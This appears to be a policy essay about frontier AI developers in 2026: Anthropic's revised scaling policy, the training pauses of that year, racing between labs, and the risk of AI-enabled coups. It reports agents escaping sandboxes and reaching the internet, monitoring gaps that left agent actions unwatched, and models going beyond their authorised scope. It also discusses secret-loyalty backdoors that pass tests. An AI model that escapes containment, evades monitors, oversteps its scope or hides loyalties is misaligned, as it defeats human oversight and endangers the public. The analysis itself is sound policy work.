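The lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Version 3.0 sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under the industry list, the developer should make a strong case that nobody, including a hostile state or the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and should provide evidence that the model won't cause one by itself. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security research, complete records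 of its AI development, alignment tests, and public risk reports that an outside expert reviews. Anthropic could do everything on its own list and still have a model that fails the industry standard.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to try to meet the industry standard when it is confident that other relevant developers are meeting it too. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. After the events of November, it is hard to say when any developer has such a lead.

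Anthropic (2026) explained the change. It had found its thresholds unexpectedly hard to apply. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by making the higher levels easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for admitting the problem.

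The policy also argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

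In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far it broke its word. He notes that Karnofsky, who was not at the company when it made the commitments, advocated the change. Karnofsky now considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy had always allowed revisions, and it had included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The employee conceded that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself.

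This is a fair defence against the charge of lying, but it shows how little the promise was worth. A promise to pause matters most when rivals carry on, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing, but the exception applied in that very case. Anthropic's account is also slightly awkward. The company counts OpenAI and Google DeepMind's adoption of broadly similar policies as a success, yet it dropped the pause because it couldn't rely on other companies to hold back. Both can be true only if those policies lacked the most important part, a reliable commitment to pause.

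The old promise might have applied soon afterwards. Cotra, giving her own reading of METR's report, said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, so it can still hold back without a rule requiring it. But it chose the length of the delay itself, and under the old policy it would have had to wait until its safeguards were ready.

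### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026.

| Company | When | What it stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | To secure its training environments after the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To check its safeguards on smaller runs first |
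| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
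| Anthropic | At least six weeks, announced in late November | Initial training of its next model | To improve security and alignment |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. It was the main source of trouble because agents attempted those tasks with real tools. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the August pause, but some work stopped for longer than two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety research.

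Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed it.

OpenAI found security problems during its September pause. It set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training after 11 days. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

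Outsiders have less reason to be confident. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

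The pauses probably did little to weaken OpenAI's position. The two-week pause in August and the 11-day pause in September totaled 25 days. If OpenAI had made no progress in that time, it would have fallen about one point behind on Epoch's index at a rate of 15 points a year, or two points at a rate of 30. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by five points, so the pauses can't explain most of that gap.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice because it left OpenAI without a new flagship in October. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the replacement on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the shelved model would have come out.

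It isn't clear that the extra time fixed the original fault. Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned" and says it commonly goes beyond what the user asked for, which sounds a lot like the reason OpenAI shelved the model's predecessor. But he also cites a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the new model scored 37.6% on alignment, four times the previous best. Much of that gain came from tasks in healthcare and insurance, where the model asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. It may be more careful in some kinds of work than in others.

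### Did rivals wait?

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models after it paused. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from all three companies within ten days in November: Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th.

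Anthropic's pause in August followed its own break-ins, and there is no good evidence that it was waiting for OpenAI.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI after both had paused, and OpenAI caught up just over a week later. A company can therefore pause for a few weeks and remain among the leaders. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a company could survive the open-ended pause Anthropic originally promised. If the safeguards had taken a year to build, a company that kept the promise would have fallen about 15 points behind, further than the best open-weight models are now.

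### Do good practices spread?

Even a company with no lead could reduce risk if others copied its precautions. Anthropic calls this a race to the top, and the best example of it is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and that these frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

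Imitation probably explains the first copies best. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, when no law required one. Government pressure can explain many of the later ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the host governments, Britain and South Korea, that they would publish such frameworks. Most of the eleven followed. SB 53 has since turned that promise into a legal duty for the largest developers in California.

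Anthropic showed that a company could write such a policy and still do business, which made it easier for lawmakers to require the same of everyone. The law then extended the practice to companies that might never have copied Anthropic, and it stops them from quietly dropping it.

The pause, the costly part of the policy, didn't spread as well. SB 53 doesn't require a company's rules to include one. Companies can also copy each other's exceptions. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning for its change the following February.

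Less burdensome practices have spread more. Anthropic says some other companies now use classifiers like its own to block help with biological weapons. After Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, OpenAI did so too, although on weaker terms. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published figures on how much its models had improved at predicting text, the first stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same. Their response will be a good test of whether companies copy each other, because publishing the figures would be a small burden.

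Accidents can change a company more than a rival's example does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, growing significantly faster after the Hugging Face incident. The incident explains that timing much better than any new law or rival's policy.

### Shareholders and boards

A company that pauses also has to withstand pressure from its shareholders. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November. If a long pause lowered the share price by 5% (an invented figure), shareholders would lose about $100 billion. Many employees own shares, so they would lose money by carrying out the pause.

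Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to protect costly decisions by organizing as public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary American company are generally supposed to put shareholders first. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This makes it harder for shareholders to sue over a pause, but it does much less to force one, because only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the balance.

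Each company also has a body meant to watch over its purpose. As Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 so that a non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model.

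These powers help only if someone is willing to use them. OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within a week because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board that ordered a long pause could meet the same resistance, especially if a rival was offering jobs to anyone who wanted to keep building.

A stock-market listing makes the pressure more visible because the company has to report its results every quarter. But it also gives the company permanent capital, so no single investor can threaten to withhold the next round of funding. Amodei announced the six-week delay within days of the listing, which suggests that new shareholders hadn't made restraint impossible, though a delay that short is a mild test.

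### Does a careful company speed up the race?

Critics argue that a careful company makes the danger worse simply by competing, because it attracts money and talented people to AI and each of its releases pushes rivals to hurry. A developer may need a long lead to be careful, and Anthropic, which was founded to be careful, ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch's index with Claude 3 Opus. No model since GPT-4 has led the index for close to a year, and the pace of progress nearly doubled from about the time Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4.

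The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was responsible. Epoch links the faster progress to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and nostalgebraist's breakdown shows that OpenAI sped up in 2024 while Anthropic did not. Google was also competing, so GPT-4 would probably have lost its lead before long even without Anthropic. And OpenAI might not have used a longer lead to be careful.

Karnofsky's reply depended on the careful company never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors had. Anthropic broke that condition by releasing Fable 5.2, which set a record, but the release's direct effect was small. Without it, the best public score would have stayed at 169 for eight more days, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Anthropic's total effect was probably larger, since OpenAI might have taken longer without Anthropic to beat, and both companies learn from each other's products.

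The critics have a stronger argument, which is that a careful company sharing the lead can speed up the race by itself but can't slow it down by itself. The most advanced company sets the frontier, so any company that moves faster than the others pushes it forward. If one company stops while another is level with it, the frontier keeps moving at nearly the same speed. The company's six-week delay may make its own next model safer, but it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time unless a rival or a government stops the others as well.

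## What if the dominant project is itself the danger?

A company with a lead of a year or more could pause work for months without losing its lead, but by then nobody else might be able to restrain it. Karnofsky assumed that Magma meant well, but several of his proposals would also help a company that didn't. Buying control of rivals would leave fewer people able to resist it, lobbying would increase its influence over the government, and defensive deployment would put its systems inside the networks of banks and power companies.

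*AGI and World Government*, by the research group Forethought, raises the more extreme possibility that the first company, country or coalition to build AGI might become a de facto world government, without anyone planning it, if AI speeds up its own development enough. Forethought also lists much less dramatic outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up.

### How a few people could seize power

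In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Today, a would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building.

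Suppose each person a plotter needs has an independent 10% chance of refusing or informing on the plot (an invented figure). If the plot needs 50 people, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 0.5%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs three people, the chance is about 73%.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for human supporters:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or general replaces staff with AI systems that obey that leader personally, whatever the law says.
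- **Secret loyalty.** Insiders at an AI developer train its systems to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. The systems pass their tests and reveal their loyalty only when it matters.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, while everyone else makes do with weaker ones.

A company's leaders could combine these in stages. They would first keep their best system private and use it to build better ones, lengthening their lead. They could plant a hidden loyalty in those systems, and each generation could pass it on while training the next. They would then sell the systems to the government, including for use in military robots. Once enough of the armed forces depended on these systems, the leaders could order a takeover. They could also avoid open force by using AI to win elections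 by manipulation or to find legal excuses for emergency powers.

Secret loyalty is the hardest of the three to detect. Hubinger and colleagues have shown that standard safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place. That behaviour had a simple trigger, though, and a loyalty that worked in complicated political situations would be harder to train into a model.

Checks on a dominant project fail if they depend on people it no longer needs. Soldiers can refuse to fire, engineers can leak documents and workers can strike, but none of this does much if machines can take over their jobs. A court ruling also has little effect if somebody else controls the systems that should carry it out. OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back in 2023 because the company couldn't run without them, but once AI can do the research, a leader could let the staff go.

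Rival developers and foreign governments are a more durable check, because they don't work for the leader and can use AI of their own. Elections would still matter, but 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* relays Daniel Kokotajlo's warning that subtle bias in chatbots could swing them without anyone noticing. He also thinks AI threatens democracy more than nuclear weapons do. In an excerpt published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he points out that a president can't easily use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, but superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would help with domestic political struggles too.

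No company could do this in late 2026, when leads lasted weeks and AI couldn't yet replace a company's staff. But the people whose refusal now matters also have to write the rules for the systems that may replace them, so safeguards will be easier to get before they are replaced.

### Everyone is the careful one

Leading AI developers have often been founded to counter a developer their founders considered more dangerous. OpenAI's founders worried about Google DeepMind. In a 2017 email later released in a lawsuit, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Elon Musk of his fear that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, so they objected to a structure that could let Musk become a dictator himself. Some of OpenAI's staff later lost confidence in it and founded Anthropic.

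Each of these groups may have sincerely believed it was the most careful developer, and one of them may even have been right. But any developer that believes this can use Karnofsky's argument to justify racing, even though only one can be right.

A careful company may also change. Its founders can leave, shareholders can replace its directors, and a government can take it over. Anyone who helps a company become dominant because they trust its present leaders is also trusting their successors.

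### Why other countries might attack it

A dominant company would alarm foreign governments even if everyone at home trusted it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's bid for AI dominance. The rival might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or it might keep control and gain the power to dominate every other state, perhaps by finding hidden nuclear submarines or building effective missile defences.

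A threatened state could therefore sabotage the project by secretly degrading its training runs, launching cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers and could be stable if countries take care. They suggest measures such as telling rivals in advance how a country would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting other countries see what happens inside them.

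The Chinese government can't easily tell a company saving its lead for safety research from one preparing to take over, and it may feel pressure to act before it loses the chance. A longer lead could therefore reduce the threat from other companies while increasing the threat from other countries.

The threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, however. Satellite photographs can show a government a new data centre but not a better algorithm, so it may not notice a sudden advance in time. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks, and bombing a data centre in the United States would risk a war. Sabotage looks more practical against a slow build-up of computing power than against AI that rapidly improves its own software, which is the case Davidson and colleagues worry about most.

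### The case for one project anyway

Several projects also have more chances to make a fatal mistake. If each of *n* independent projects has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, three projects carry a 14.3% risk.

With only one project, inspectors would have fewer places to watch, and no domestic rival would pressure it to rush. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided post against a single project, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate when many groups are developing AI.

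Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds most of these benefits uncertain. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Rivals also have reasons to expose each other's failures and to look more responsible. A merger might lengthen the American lead by pooling computing power, or it might frighten China into speeding up. A single project would be harder to steal from, but spies would also put more effort into it.

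Whether one dominant project is safer than several depends heavily on how likely its owners are to abuse their position. Suppose there are three evenly matched projects, each with a 5% chance of a fatal error, and a 2% chance that somebody uses AI to seize power. A single project with the same 5% chance of error is then safer overall only if its chance of leading to a seizure is below about 11.6%. If the three projects use such similar methods that they would all make the same mistake together, having three adds no accident risk, and the limit falls to 2%. Racing would raise the limit by making each of the three more careless. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Forethought tentatively guesses that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

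### Safeguards, and who has adopted them

Davidson and colleagues want developers to make rules against using AI to seize power, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share advanced systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a single hidden loyalty can't disable every system. Forethought suggests that a single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and accept limits on its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby.

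Companies have adopted parts of some of these safeguards, often for other reasons.

| Safeguard | The closest any company has come | The main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outside oversight | METR's staff at Anthropic have roughly the access of its own risk assessors | They can report a problem but can't stop the work |
| Divided authority | Trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors, and an OpenAI safety committee can halt a release | Halting a release doesn't stop leaders from using a model privately |
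| Published rules for the AI | Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave | Anthropic's rules don't cover some specialised models |
| Records of internal use | Anthropic plans to keep complete records of its AI development | Records help only if someone independent can read them |
| Shared access | Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview | The company chose the organisations |
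| Tests for secret loyalty | Apollo is checking whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company | Insiders who plant a loyalty are a different problem |

AI developers' published rules for their models are the most direct attempt to replace the people who might once have refused to help seize power. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude's behavior in January 2026 that asks the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI says in its Model Spec that nobody should use its models to erode participation in civic life.

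A rule like this is useful against an executive who can only give the model instructions, but much less so against one who can order retraining to remove the rule. It therefore needs the other safeguards, particularly training records that outsiders can check. The rule could also lose the company military customers, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

Anthropic has acknowledged the wider problem. The industry list in its scaling policy covers misuse by a developer's own chief executive, but the company hasn't promised to meet that list if other developers don't. OpenAI now has a small Strategic Futures team. Ball writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the team asks how a free society can preserve individual rights as AI transforms it. Setting up the team is a modest step, because it doesn't limit what the company's leaders can do.

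The weakness of all these safeguards is that a dominant project follows them only as long as its leaders choose to or somebody can force the leaders to. A company with strong competitors, by contrast, has to behave reasonably well or lose customers and staff. Forethought notes that such rules are easier to abandon than competition is.

### The alternatives

Each alternative to a dominant, careful company gives the important decisions to different people.

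| Approach | Who decides | Who checks | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful company | Its leaders | Its board and the evaluators it invites | Nobody else may be strong enough to correct them |
| Several balanced developers | Each company, within the law | Rivals, regulators and customers | Others can resist an abuse, but one fatal accident is enough |
| A government-led project | Political leaders and officials | Legislators, courts and cleared inspectors | Voters can replace the leaders, unless the leaders use AI to stay in power |
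| An international halt | The governments that agree to it | Inspectors of chips and data centres | The world loses years of benefits, or a secret project gets ahead |
| Plan A (the 2026 slowdown proposal) | Governments set limits, and companies compete within them | Other governments, rival companies and the public | Both sides disable their newer data centres and the race resumes |
| Resilience | Many companies, users and regulators | Courts, the press and local defenders | Society repairs the damage, if it is small enough to repair |

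**Several evenly matched developers** would be the best protection against a coup, since each would have AI capable of resisting the others. The world had something close to this in late 2026, but the developers were also racing each other. The balance may not last if AI speeds up AI research, so someone would have to deliberately keep the companies roughly level.

A government-led project would have a public mandate, better protection against spies and the power to stop its domestic rivals. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But such a project would put the most powerful AI under the same control as the army and the police. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate company. A government project's director who refused would probably lose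 their job. The project's secrecy would also make it harder for Congress and the courts to notice abuses.

**An international halt** would remove the need to trust anyone with superintelligence for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Supporters disagree about how to use the time, and some hope to make people more intelligent. If researchers found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, a halt would have to control ideas as well as machines.

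**The slowdown with widely spread power**, called Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit where Kokotajlo works. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists six authors, who want to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Plan A starts with an agreement between the United States and China to prohibit rapid, AI-driven improvement of AI. Developers would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. This would let companies in several countries catch up, so no company or president ended up in sole control. Each government would regulate its own companies but could check everyone else's. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and checking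 them would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new one.

Plan A also has to prepare for the agreement collapsing. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if they started racing again they might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A therefore makes the new data centres easy to destroy. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the United States could build its own in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, where the other country could destroy them with less risk of a world war. This is the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that the countries agree to it in advance.

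The authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He prefers it because he thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not if the race continues. He also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress.

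Plan A's openness is also its most disputed feature. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that published research could reveal a method efficient enough to build superintelligence outside the large data centres, and wanted strict limits on publishing and inspectors from both countries inside the laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then learn the method and could use it secretly. Neither arrangement is safe if such a method exists, but publication would make it available to far more people. Someone who appears to be a co-author conceded that Plan S, a longer stop described in the same scenario, might even be better.

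Others doubt the economics. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a policy researcher, who complains that the authors expect explosive growth too soon and assume that AI companies will capture all the profits. The authors reply that they don't believe the companies would capture them all, and that Plan A would cut the companies' profits significantly. This loss of profits gives the companies a good reason to lobby against the plan.

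Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend **resilience** as the alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools, and they doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this concentrates power, creates single points of failure and leaves everyone else worse prepared when the restrictions fail. They would rather strengthen defences at the points attackers target, for example by having email providers block phishing messages whichever model wrote them. They also favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and competition among developers.

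Events in 2026 gave this view some support, since Hugging Face itself detected and investigated the July break-in. But the growing backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows that resilience has been slow to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works when people have time to learn from a failure, but Kokotajlo mainly fears a failure that stays hidden until it is too late to correct.
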